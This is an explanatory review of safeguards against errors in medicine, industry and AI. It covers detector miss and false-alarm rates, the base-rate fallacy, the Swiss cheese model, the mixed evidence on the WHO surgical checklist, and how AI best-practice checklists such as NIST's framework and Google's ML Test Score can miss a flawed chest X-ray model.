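# Safeguards for AI and automated systems: checklists, rules, monitors and learned error correction

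## What is a safeguard, and how is its reliability measured?

A safeguard is anything that people add to a system to prevent, detect, correct or contain its errors. Examples include the checklist a nurse reads before giving a drug, the pressure sensor that keeps a train door from closing on a passenger, the alarm on a computer network, and a language model that checks another model's answer before a customer sees it. In ordinary safety engineering, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it, engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how bad each would be, and choose safeguards to match. Machine learning complicates this process because a vision system that learned from examples will always make some mistakes, and so will a safeguard that relies on learned vision. For example, a driver-assistance system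 that should not operate in fog needs a fog detector, which will sometimes be wrong. Engineers therefore need to measure the safeguard's own error rate.

### Kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards prevent errors or the accidents that would follow from them. Platform doors that open only when a train is in the station keep passengers off the track, however badly the train's obstacle detector performs. Others only detect: they raise an alarm and leave the decision to somebody else. A corrective safeguard changes the output or the action, as when a safety controller registers from a gyroscope that a train is leaning too far in a curve and applies the brakes. Containment comes after the error and limits the damage. An undo button contains, and so does a rule that a train must run slower, with more distance to possible obstacles, once its laser sensor has failed. (The train examples come from CMU's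 *Planning for Mistakes*, a Carnegie Mellon University textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts.)

These labels depend on which event one counts as the error. A pharmacy computer that blocks an overdose has detected a prescribing error and prevented an administration error.

The kind of checker matters at least as much. A person with a checklist can notice problems that aren't on it, but people tire and get used to dismissing prompts. A fixed rule, such as a maximum dose per kilogram, works the same way every time but stops only the errors its author foresaw. A statistical monitor compares the present case with a record of past ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, worked on software that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They measured the brightness, saturation,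 entropy and amount of edges in every training image, and one of their monitors rejects any new image with an extreme value on any of these four measures. A learned model, such as a classifier that screens suggested e-mail replies for offensive language, is trained on examples to recognize errors.

An early example of the trade-off between rules and statistics comes from computer security. Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts signatures with anomaly detection. Signatures are fixed descriptions of known attacks, so they catch those attacks quickly but have trouble with new ones. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, so it can catch a new attack, but an intruder may be able to train the detector to accept his activity as normal.

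### One wrong drug order

Amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, comes in a conventional form and in lipid-based forms that doctors give in much higher doses. *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, published in 2013 by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, describes a physician who ordered 375 mg of the conventional form for a leukaemia patient who weighed 75 kg. That is 5 mg per kilogram, and the safe maximum is 1.5. The ordering system displayed a warning about the maximum, and the physician pressed Enter, which cleared it. The pharmacist's screen named the conventional product, but the pharmacist mistook the order for a lipid form and obtained the special approval that form required. The printed label was for the conventional drug, and the pharmacy prepared it. The nurse who gave it did not know that the two forms have different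 doses. Within three hours the patient's heart stopped, and the patient died.

Almost every kind of safeguard was used, or could have been, on that path. An order screen that shows brand names beside the lipid forms might have prevented the slip. The fixed rule did produce a warning, but it was a "soft stop", which the user can pass with little or no action. A "hard stop" blocks the order until somebody changes it. ISMP argues for hard stops at a few catastrophic doses, and for a fixed limit in milligrams where staff do not reliably enter the patient's weight. The pharmacist could have used a checklist of drug, dose and indication. A statistical monitor might have compared 375 mg with the hospital's usual doses of this product, and a learned model might have checked the order against the diagnosis. Correction would have been harder than detection because the dose was right for a lipid form.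 An automatic corrector would have had to determine whether the physician had picked the wrong product or typed the wrong number.

There were at most three hours for containment. There was more time in *Medication Overdose*, a case from PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A patient received about three times the right dose of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, and the blood level reached 98, against a normal therapeutic range of 10 to 20. A pharmacist noticed the same day, the staff withheld the drug until the level came down, and the patient recovered.

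A check also needs a reference to compare the case with, and it fails when that reference is wrong. In 2013 the hospital of the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). The nurse thought the dose looked large, but when she scanned the bar code on the first pill, the screen confirmed 39 because the order contained the error (The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) has her account). The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. In a second phenytoin case on PSNet, the order was correct at 800 mg, but the nurse read it as 8,000 mg, collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines, and gave a fatal dose. Even a perfect dose check on the ordering screen would have missed this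 error, because the nurse made it after the order was entered.

Figures from an Ethiopian hospital fit this pattern. *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events* traced errors among hospitalised children in early 2014. Nurses giving the drugs caught 15 of the 21 errors that pharmacists had made in dispensing. Of 235 errors in the physicians' orders, staff caught 15 at transcription, 5 at dispensing and none at the bedside. The numbers are small, but one likely reason for the difference is that a nurse can check a bottle against an order much more easily than she can judge whether the order is right.

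### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Three proportions describe how reliable a detector is. The miss rate is the share of real errors that it fails to flag or stop. The false alarm rate is the share of correct cases that it wrongly flags or stops. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that point to a real error. These proportions have different denominators (real errors, correct cases and alarms, respectively), and most confusion about detectors comes from mixing them up.

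The whole chain of people in the Ethiopian hospital missed 215 of 235 ordering errors, or 91.5%. Vázquez-Cornejo, Morales-Ríos and colleagues found in *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* that staff at a Mexican children's hospital intercepted only 3.7% of prescribing errors, a miss rate of 96.3%.

Suppose a hospital uses a far better detector to check 10,000 drug orders, 1% of which are wrong. The detector misses 10% of the wrong orders and flags 5% of the correct ones.

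| | Wrong orders | Correct orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 90 errors and misses 10. It also raises 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 alarms are real, about 15%. Nothing is wrong with the detector. Correct orders outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, and a small share of a large group swamps a large share of a small one. If *b* is the base rate of errors, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

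positive predictive value = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The base rate can matter more than the quality of the detector. The review *Medication-related adverse events in health care* reports errors in about 7% of prescriptions. At that rate, the same detector would catch 630 errors and raise 465 false alarms, so 58% of its alarms would be real. If only one order in a thousand were wrong, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Reading "90% accurate" as "90% of alarms are right" is an example of the base-rate fallacy.

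Axelsson calculated how severe the effect is when errors are very rare. He assumed a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even a detector that misses nothing then needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share much less, to 58% at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

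Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, and we can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many extra false alarms result from lowering it. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold so that its detector misses 5% of errors instead of 10%, and the false alarm rate doubles to 10%. The detector then catches five more wrong orders but raises 495 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra error caught.

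False alarms waste time and also lead people to stop responding. Axelsson had no experiments on network guards, but he concluded from studies of power stations, mills and ships that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its signals are false. When only 15% of alarms are real, a prescriber who dismisses a warning without reading it is right 85 times in 100. Suppose prescribers dismiss half of the true alarms along with the false ones. The software still misses 10% of errors, but the safeguard, which includes the person who responds to the software, now misses 55%. Tests of the software alone would count the amphotericin warning as a success.

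Misses are also harder to count than false alarms because the alarm log doesn't record them. In *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose*, Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues (2020) looked for misses by reviewing every adult who received paracetamol in a Swiss hospital in 2017, identifying those given more than 4 g or 60 mg per kilogram in a day, and comparing that list with the alerts. Incident reports cannot replace such a search. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory counted 811 prescribing errors that caused serious events between 2004 and 2016, 38 of which needed life-saving intervention or contributed to a death. A miss rate can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the errors that were caught.

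### Measures for the whole system

A 10% miss rate is tolerable if the system seldom errs but alarming if it errs often. Two further measures account for this by using all cases as the denominator. Residual hazard is the share in which the system is wrong and the safeguard misses the error. Availability cost is the share in which the system is right but the safeguard rejects its output.

residual hazard = missed errors / all cases = *bm*

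availability cost = false alarms / all cases = (1 − *b*)*f*

In the hospital example, the detector reduces the hazard from 1% to a residual hazard of 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000. The safety gain is the difference, 0.9 percentage points. The availability loss is 4.95%, assuming a flag stops the order.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced these measures in a more general form. It gives every situation a safety score and a mission score. Residual hazard is the average gap in safety score between the monitored system and one with perfect perception, and availability cost is the average mission score lost because of the monitor. The simple counts above treat all errors as equally bad, even though overlooking a pedestrian on the road is a worse mistake for a car than overlooking one on the pavement. The general form can account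 for this difference, and for the fact that a wrong rejection is sometimes dangerous in itself. However, the results depend on scores that somebody has to choose.

Dario and colleagues applied the simple counts to 2,212 synthetic landing images, 20.2% of which their runway detector got wrong. One monitor, which compared values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections, left a residual hazard of 16.2% at an availability cost of 6.6%. By the earlier measures, this monitor missed four in five errors, yet 38% of its rejections were correct. That is more than double the figure for the much better hospital detector, because errors were twenty times as common in the landing images. Positive predictive value depends on the base rate of errors, so it reveals little about a detector when that rate is unknown.

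Chemical plants and similar sites use another measure for their shutdown systems, the automatic devices that close a valve or stop a reactor when a reading goes out of bounds. These devices may go years without being needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the measure as the probability that the system is in a failed state when a demand occurs. Engineers call it the probability of failure on demand. This miss rate grows with the time since the last test, because a valve can seize without anyone noticing. If hidden dangerous failures arise at a constant low rate λ, and a complete test every τ years finds and repairs them, the average probability is roughly λτ/2. A rate of 0.02 a year with yearly tests gives 1%, and testing every two years doubles it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented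 Systems* that real tests often leave some failure modes unrevealed. For example, a canister of explosion-suppressing powder can't be tested without using it up.

The target is the accident rate a site can tolerate divided by the rate of demands, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains. If the process runs out of bounds once every ten years and the site will accept one accident every thousand years, the shutdown system can fail on at most one demand in a hundred. Standards group these targets into integrity levels. For systems that face more than about one demand a year, the measure is how often they fail over time, rather than the fraction of demands they fail on.

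Mechanical parts such as valves and axles fail more or less at random, so a probability describes their failures well. Software can instead fail consistently on particular kinds of input. The CMU chapter gives the example of an obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails on wheelchair users. A single percentage for a learned detector is always an average over a particular mix of cases, and it may not hold for a different mix.

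### Layers of defence

Every safeguard misses something, so engineers put several in a row so that an error that passes one still meets another. This is called defence in depth, and its best-known illustration is the Swiss cheese model of the British psychologist James Reason. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, likened each layer to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and violations of people at the scene. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or a badly designed alarm, which managers and designers may have created years before. The model took about ten years to reach its familiar form, with direct influence from John Wreathall, according to Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*. Hospitals now use it routinely. Chin,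 Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Levels Involved in Prescribing the Wrong Medication*, sorted a mix-up between a nausea drug and an epilepsy drug into four slices, from the nurse who picked the wrong name on a screen to the patient who took the pills. *Hot cheese* notes that critics find the model too simple and too static, and proposes a replacement. Each new slice multiplies the protection only if its holes are unrelated to those in the other slices. They were related in the amphotericin case, where the same confusion between two forms of one drug affected the order, the pharmacist's check and the nurse's check.

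### Detection, behaviour and harm

Studies of safeguards report three kinds of result, and a good result of one kind does not imply a good result of another. A detection score gives the miss rate and false alarm rate on cases with known answers. A change in behaviour means that people or machines act differently with the safeguard in place. For example, a prescriber alters an order, a car brakes, or a team completes its checklist. A reduction in harm means fewer people get hurt.

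When people ignore alarms, detecting a problem doesn't change what they do. Even when a safeguard does change behaviour, it may not prevent harm. In the nausea-drug case, the pharmacist went over the medicine with the patient, as good practice requires, but the patient still went home with the wrong pills. For machines, researchers can test the whole chain from detection to harm fairly cleanly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations in which researchers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it averted and the unnecessary interventions it made. Hospitals can't rerun a patient's care in this way, so they have to compare groups of patients. Because serious harm is rare, the groups must be large, which is one reason detection scores are much more common than evidence on harm.

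Most errors injure nobody. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, a Japanese study, found 398 medication errors. Of these, 166 injured a patient, 186 could have but did not, and 46 carried no risk. A detector that flagged only the 232 harmless errors would have caught 58% of all errors and prevented no injuries. The same wards recorded 955 drug injuries in total. Most were side effects of treatment without any error, so a safeguard that removed every error would still have left 789.

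## Do checklists for operators reduce harm?

There is good evidence that checklists change what operators do, but weaker evidence that they save lives. Most of the evidence on deaths comes from surgery, where estimates range from a fall of nearly half to no clear change.

### How the lists work

An operator's checklist is for people who already know the job but may forget a step, often after an interruption. The practice is usually traced to a crash in October 1935, when Boeing's Model 299, a prototype bomber, stalled soon after take-off in Ohio because its crew had left the control surfaces locked. The plane was flown by an experienced test pilot, so more training was not an obvious remedy. Army pilots began to use short written lists instead.

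Pilots use checklists in two ways. With a "read and do" list, they read each step and do it before going on to the next. With a "do and confirm" list, the crew sets up the aircraft from memory, then checks the result against the list. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener described both methods in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), a study for NASA that drew on interviews with airline pilots and observation of flights. Crews using a read-and-do list have little to remember, but if they lose their place after a radio call they can skip a step, and no later check will reveal it. With a do-and-confirm list, crews have two chances to complete each step, first from memory and then from the list.

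A checklist helps catch an omission only if the crew looks at each item. Degani and Wiener found that some pilots read out several items in one breath, or answered from habit without checking the switch. In that case, the same lapse that caused the omission also keeps the crew from catching it. They recommended that pilots reply with the actual setting, such as the flap angle, rather than "set" or "checked". They also recommended putting the most critical items near the top, in case an interruption cut the list short.

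The World Health Organization's 2008 Surgical Safety Checklist is mostly a do-and-confirm list. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation, any allergies and the risk of heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, everyone in the room states their name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and someone confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, the nurse reads out the needle and sponge counts, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

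Some of these items are reminders. Others, such as the introductions, are meant to get people talking, in the hope that a nurse who has already spoken will speak up if something looks wrong. The list also requires a pause, which most operating teams did not take before.

### The surgical evidence

The surgical checklist became famous through a before-and-after study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). The study followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The hospitals ranged from large ones in Seattle and London to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

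The hospitals also recorded whether six basic steps were done, which allows a rough estimate of the checklist's miss rate. The last column below shows the share of errors that still occurred with the checklist in use, counting the omissions before its introduction as the errors it was meant to prevent.

| Step | Done before | Done after | Omissions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken confirmation of patient and site | 54.4% | 92.3% | 17% |
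| Sponge count | 84.6% | 94.6% | 35% |
| Antibiotics at the right time | 56.1% | 82.6% | 40% |
| Pulse oximeter in use | 93.6% | 96.8% | 50% |
| Airway evaluation | 64.0% | 77.2% | 63% |
| Enough intravenous lines when expecting heavy bleeding | 58.1% | 63.2% | 88% |

The checklist worked best for the step that only requires talking, and worst for the one that may require inserting another line in the patient. Even with the checklist, 43% of patients did not get all six steps.

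Results from individual hospitals make it harder to say why patients did better. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist works by preventing forgotten steps. Excluding that hospital, overall complications still fell from about 10% to 7%. But another hospital carried out all six steps for 94% of its patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, and its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork or chance might explain that. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but staff without an observer still knew about the study.

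A much larger test took place in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals adopted one between 2008 and 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before the change with three months after it in 101 hospitals, a total of more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate hardly changed (3.86% to 3.82%). The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the halving of deaths reported in 2009 but leaves room for a modest benefit. A real difference of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 60 fewer deaths in those three months.

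The evidence from Scotland is much more favourable to the checklist. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (2019), Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues tracked hospital deaths across 6.8 million surgical admissions from 2000 to 2014. The death rate was almost flat until 2007, fell quickly while hospitals adopted the checklist between 2008 and 2010, and then fell more slowly. By 2014 it was 0.46%, compared with 0.72% if the earlier trend had continued, a relative reduction that the paper puts at 36.6%. The death rate did not fall in the same way among patients who had no operation.

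However, the list reached Scottish hospitals as part of a national safety programme that also trained staff, worked to reduce infections and blood clots, and displayed figures on checklist use in the operating suites. Ramsay and colleagues accept that their data can't establish the cause. Two of them, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, had helped to design the list.

A randomised trial can deal with background changes better than either kind of study. At two Norwegian hospitals, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), drew lots for the order in which five surgical specialties would adopt the list, at intervals of three or four weeks. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, the specialties still waiting provided a comparison without the list. Complications fell from 19.9% of procedures to 11.5% where teams completed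 all three parts of the list. The paper also reports a rate of 12.4% with patients whose teams had not done so included, which addresses critics' objection to leaving them out. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. The mix of operations changed during the trial, and although the effect remained after an adjustment for this, Haugen and colleagues ran the adjustment only on procedures where the full list was completed.

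Many surgical complications begin before or after the patient is in the operating room. A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* (Storesund, Haugen and colleagues, 2020), therefore added lists from SURPASS, a Dutch system that gives individual clinicians their own checks before and after surgery. Three departments introduced the lists in an order that was not randomised. Complications rose from 14.7% to 16.5%, but after adjustment for time and the mix of patients, the odds of a complication were 27% lower with the new lists.

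One reason to adjust is that neurosurgery's share of the procedures more than doubled. Another is that complications were also rising in departments without the new lists, possibly because hospitals had begun to code them more thoroughly for payment. But the result changes direction under adjustment, so its reliability depends on how good the adjustment is. Deaths did not change significantly either way. Staff completed all five preoperative lists for only 5.6% of procedures, and the share with a complete WHO list fell from 73% to 66% after the extra lists were introduced. The drop may reflect checklist fatigue, although the changing mix of departments could have contributed.

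Recent reviews don't settle whether surgical checklists reduce harm. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies, but this count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Deaths rose in a Swiss study among the 13, so the other 12 must include the Ontario study, where the fall was not statistically significant. *Safety of surgery* set out to grade the meta-analyses of the WHO checklist but had only three to assess.

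An older review is more informative because it separates significant changes from the rest. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) examined 25 studies. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that counted them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. Only four studies had a control group observed over the same period. In one of the studies with positive results, a randomised trial of 700 patients in India, 5.7% died with the checklist and 10% without it.

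According to de Jager and colleagues, no study in a developed country found a significant fall in deaths, while three quarters of those in developing countries did. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because their table matches the eight hospitals in the 2009 study to countries in the wrong order. The hospital it labels as Jordanian, where deaths fell significantly, was in a high-income country. But the 2009 study's own breakdown also shows a larger effect at poorer sites. The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% there, and from 0.9% to 0.6% at richer sites, where the change was not significant. A checklist can help more where teams skip more steps without one.

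### Why the studies disagree

In 2019 the BMJ published a debate titled *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach, who led the Ontario study, and the surgeon Justin Dimick argued that it was. They found it implausible that the checklist could halve deaths, because modern hospitals already required most of its steps and no single step had been shown to reduce surgical deaths. Haynes and Gawande defended the checklist.

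One explanation critics give is that deaths after surgery were already falling, so any before-and-after study would overstate the checklist's effect. Evidence from Auckland's main hospital, one of the eight in the 2009 study, fits this explanation. A longer study there by Moore and colleagues (2021), summarised by Qaiser and colleagues, found that outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist was introduced. Scotland does not fit as well, because its death rate was flat until the programme began. The 2009 study also lasted less than a year, a short time for a general trend to halve deaths. Background progress can't explain the Ontario result, because it would have made the checklist there look better than it was.

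Small samples explain more, since the 2009 study rests on roughly 90 deaths and the first Norwegian trial on about 50, against nearly 1,500 in Ontario. With so few deaths, an estimate can be far too high or far too low, and hospitals are more likely to publish the encouraging ones. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If each hospital had studied only itself, and the six had been more eager to publish, the literature would have contained a series of successes even though the provincial average barely changed.

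The defenders prefer another explanation, that many teams tick the list without doing the checks. From mid-2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such numbers in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Interviews support the doubt. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, spoke in 2011 to 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. One Ontario surgeon gave the reason: a nurse who leaves the box blank will have to explain to a manager why the operation went ahead.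 Others described surgeons who were out of the room and colleagues who rolled their eyes. Many hospitals had rewritten the list to suit their existing routines, and in doing so had sometimes removed the moments at which the team was supposed to talk. Only about 6% of the people invited gave an interview, so the study can't tell us how common all this was. (Urbach was one of its authors, so the critics take this explanation seriously too.)

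*Surgical checklists* (O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues, 2013), a survey of 107 operating-theatre staff at an Irish hospital, found much the same thing. In all three professions, the most common response was to disagree strongly that everybody stops and listens while somebody reads the list. Yet the most common response to the statement that the list reduces human error was to agree strongly. Anaesthetists complained that the reading often came just when they were busy with the patient's airway.

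So staff do sometimes tick items they haven't done, but it is harder to say whether this explains Ontario's result. Haynes and Gawande replied that Urbach had measured too early, included many minor outpatient procedures with hardly any deaths to prevent, and studied a mandate without proper support. They contrasted Ontario with Scotland, where they put the fall in deaths at 39%, though that figure matches the simple drop between 2000 and 2014 rather than the Scottish paper's comparison with the earlier trend. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training.

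Some of this reply is weaker than it sounds. Among Ontario's inpatients alone, deaths went from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative fall of about 8% that, like the overall fall, was not statistically significant. The 2009 hospitals also had little time to practise. They introduced the list over a week to a month, using lectures, written materials or direct guidance along with a video, a teleconference and a visit, and resumed collecting data in the first week of use. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational programme of their own, though the ministry did not require formal team training. If the list needs thorough preparation to work, the 2009 result is hard to explain.

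A deeper problem with the argument from compliance is that patients whose teams complete the checklist may differ from those whose teams don't. At one Dutch hospital, teams fully completed the list for only 39% of operations. According to Urbach and colleagues, the odds of death fell steeply among those patients, did not fall where the list was partly complete, and rose by more than half where nobody completed it. Going without a list can't have made patients worse off than they were before the list existed, so the patients without one must have been different to begin with, perhaps because their operations were more urgent. The same problem applies to hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme, which are probably better run than those that drop out. South Carolina as a whole showed no effect on deaths. Haynes and Gawande answer "We do not disagree" to the charge that such studies simply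 identify hospitals that were going to improve, and add that even motivated teams need tools.

On this evidence, a list that teams really use probably reduces complications, and it may reduce deaths, especially where basic steps are often missing. That is a more modest claim than the one that spread the list around the world. Ontario is the best guide to what a health ministry can expect from ordering hospitals to use the list and report the figures, and the effect there was too small to detect with confidence. A trial that gave every hospital the list and randomly assigned coaching to some of them would show how much the coaching adds.

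### Missed steps in simulated emergencies

Deaths are an imprecise measure of whether checklists prevent forgotten steps. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues counted those steps directly as 17 operating-room teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, including cardiac arrest, severe allergic reaction and massive bleeding. Each team had crisis checklists available for some emergencies and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps without the checklists and 6% with them, and every team did better with them.

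By the measure used in the table above, about a quarter of the omissions remained. That is better than the result for most items on the WHO list in real hospitals, but the conditions were easier. The teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, and the lists covered emergencies the researchers had chosen. In an emergency, the team also reads what to do next, including steps that people may not recall under stress, whereas teams mostly use the WHO list to check whether somebody has already done something. Emergencies of this kind are rare in any one hospital, so even experts get little practice at them. The trial could not show whether more real patients would survive, but it is good evidence that these lists reduce omissions when people use them.

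### What a list cannot catch

A checklist covers only the hazards its writers thought of. The WHO list partly addresses this with open questions, such as asking the surgeon about critical or unexpected steps, but a team can report only the dangers it has noticed. Listing every imaginable hazard isn't practical either. The SURPASS lists covered far more stages of the patient's care than the WHO list does, and staff rarely completed all of them.

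Checklists are also poor at catching wrong judgements. The WHO list has staff confirm that somebody has evaluated the patient's airway, and an anaesthetist who evaluated it badly can truthfully answer yes. Staff also confirm that the planned operation matches the patient's consent, and the two will match even if the diagnosis behind both is wrong. Nurses in the Ethiopian hospital had the same problem when they checked drugs against faulty orders. Crisis checklists depend on the team's initial diagnosis, so a team that mistakes an allergic reaction for bleeding will carefully follow the wrong page.

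Some emergencies also leave operators too little time to read a checklist, so airlines make pilots memorise the first actions for a few of them. In January 2009 a US Airways jet struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet over New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The crew turned to the checklist for a double engine failure, but its designers had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to work through several pages. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots got through about a third of it before they landed on the Hudson River, three and a half minutes after the collision. The captain had already started the auxiliary power unit, a step in the part of the checklist the crew never reached, and this kept the aircraft's electrical systems running.

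## Do best-practice checklists make AI systems safer?

Checklists for people who build, buy or audit AI systems are good at revealing skipped work but much worse at revealing work done badly. Research has mostly measured what practitioners think of the checklists and how fully they follow them, so the effect on errors and injuries is hard to judge.

### Judgements instead of observations

A surgical team uses its checklist in the middle of a task, and someone in the room can check most of the items by looking or listening. Companies and hospitals use AI checklists much earlier, and many of the items call for a judgement, such as whether the training data are representative. To answer that, a developer has to decide which patients the system will be used on, which differences between them matter, and how closely the data must match those patients. Two honest developers can disagree about the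 same data. The person answering may also want to launch the product, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed for years.

Many lists hide this difficulty by using yes-or-no questions. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, give the example of asking whether a company has a process for assessing risks. The company can truthfully answer yes even if its process misses the main risk. They suggest that AI developers should learn more from structural engineering than from aviation, because structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed what could go wrong.

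### Three lists and one flawed tool

A real flaw makes it easier to compare the lists. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Given one patient with a collapsed lung and one without, the model gave the first a higher score 87% of the time. But many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The figure was 94% for them and only 77% for those without a drain. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, so it worked worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

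A hospital considering buying a tool with this flaw might start with the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework lists 72 desirable outcomes under four headings: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's purpose and risks), Measure (tests) and Manage (decisions about the risks). An online playbook suggests actions for each outcome. Both are voluntary, and NIST presents the playbook as suggestions rather than a checklist. The table goes through the first six items under Manage.

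| Item | What an honest user would find | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Decide whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead | Nobody has weighed the harms against the benefits | A tool with a good average score that fails the patients who matter most |
| 1.2 Rank the risks | A serious risk has no staff or money assigned to it | A risk that nobody listed |
| 1.3 Plan a response to each major risk | A major risk has no plan | A plan that doesn't work |
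| 1.4 Document the remaining risks for buyers and users | The seller has kept quiet about a known weakness | A weakness the seller doesn't know about |
| 2.1 Provide resources and consider alternatives without AI | Nobody has considered a simpler method | An unfair comparison with the simpler method |
| 2.2 Keep the system working after launch | Nobody plans to check whether performance drifts | Checks that track the wrong measure |

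A hospital could complete all six items in good faith and still buy the X-ray tool. The decisions under Manage depend on test results from Map and Measure, and if the tester reported only the overall 87%, nothing in the table would reveal the problem with drains. The work would still help if a radiologist noticed the flaw after launch, because the hospital would already have somebody responsible for dealing with it and might have another method to fall back on.

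Engineers had written more specific lists before NIST published its own. Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score* in 2017. It contains 28 tests, seven in each of four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so good work on the data can't make up for a lack of monitoring. A team with group totals of 6, 5, 5 and 1 gets a final score of 1.

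Many of these tests have observable results. The data group includes tests of the code that prepares the inputs, and one team that worked through the list found a thousand-line file of this code with no tests. The infrastructure tests, if answered honestly, would show whether a team can return to the previous version of its model and whether it releases new versions to all users at once. The monitoring tests would show whether the live system processes its inputs differently from the training system, a common fault that produces no error message. One of the model tests checks whether quality is good enough on all important "slices" of the data. This test is the most likely to expose the X-ray flaw, but only if somebody thinks of comparing patients with and without drains. A team that only compared men with women, or one scanner with another, would pass the test and miss the flaw.

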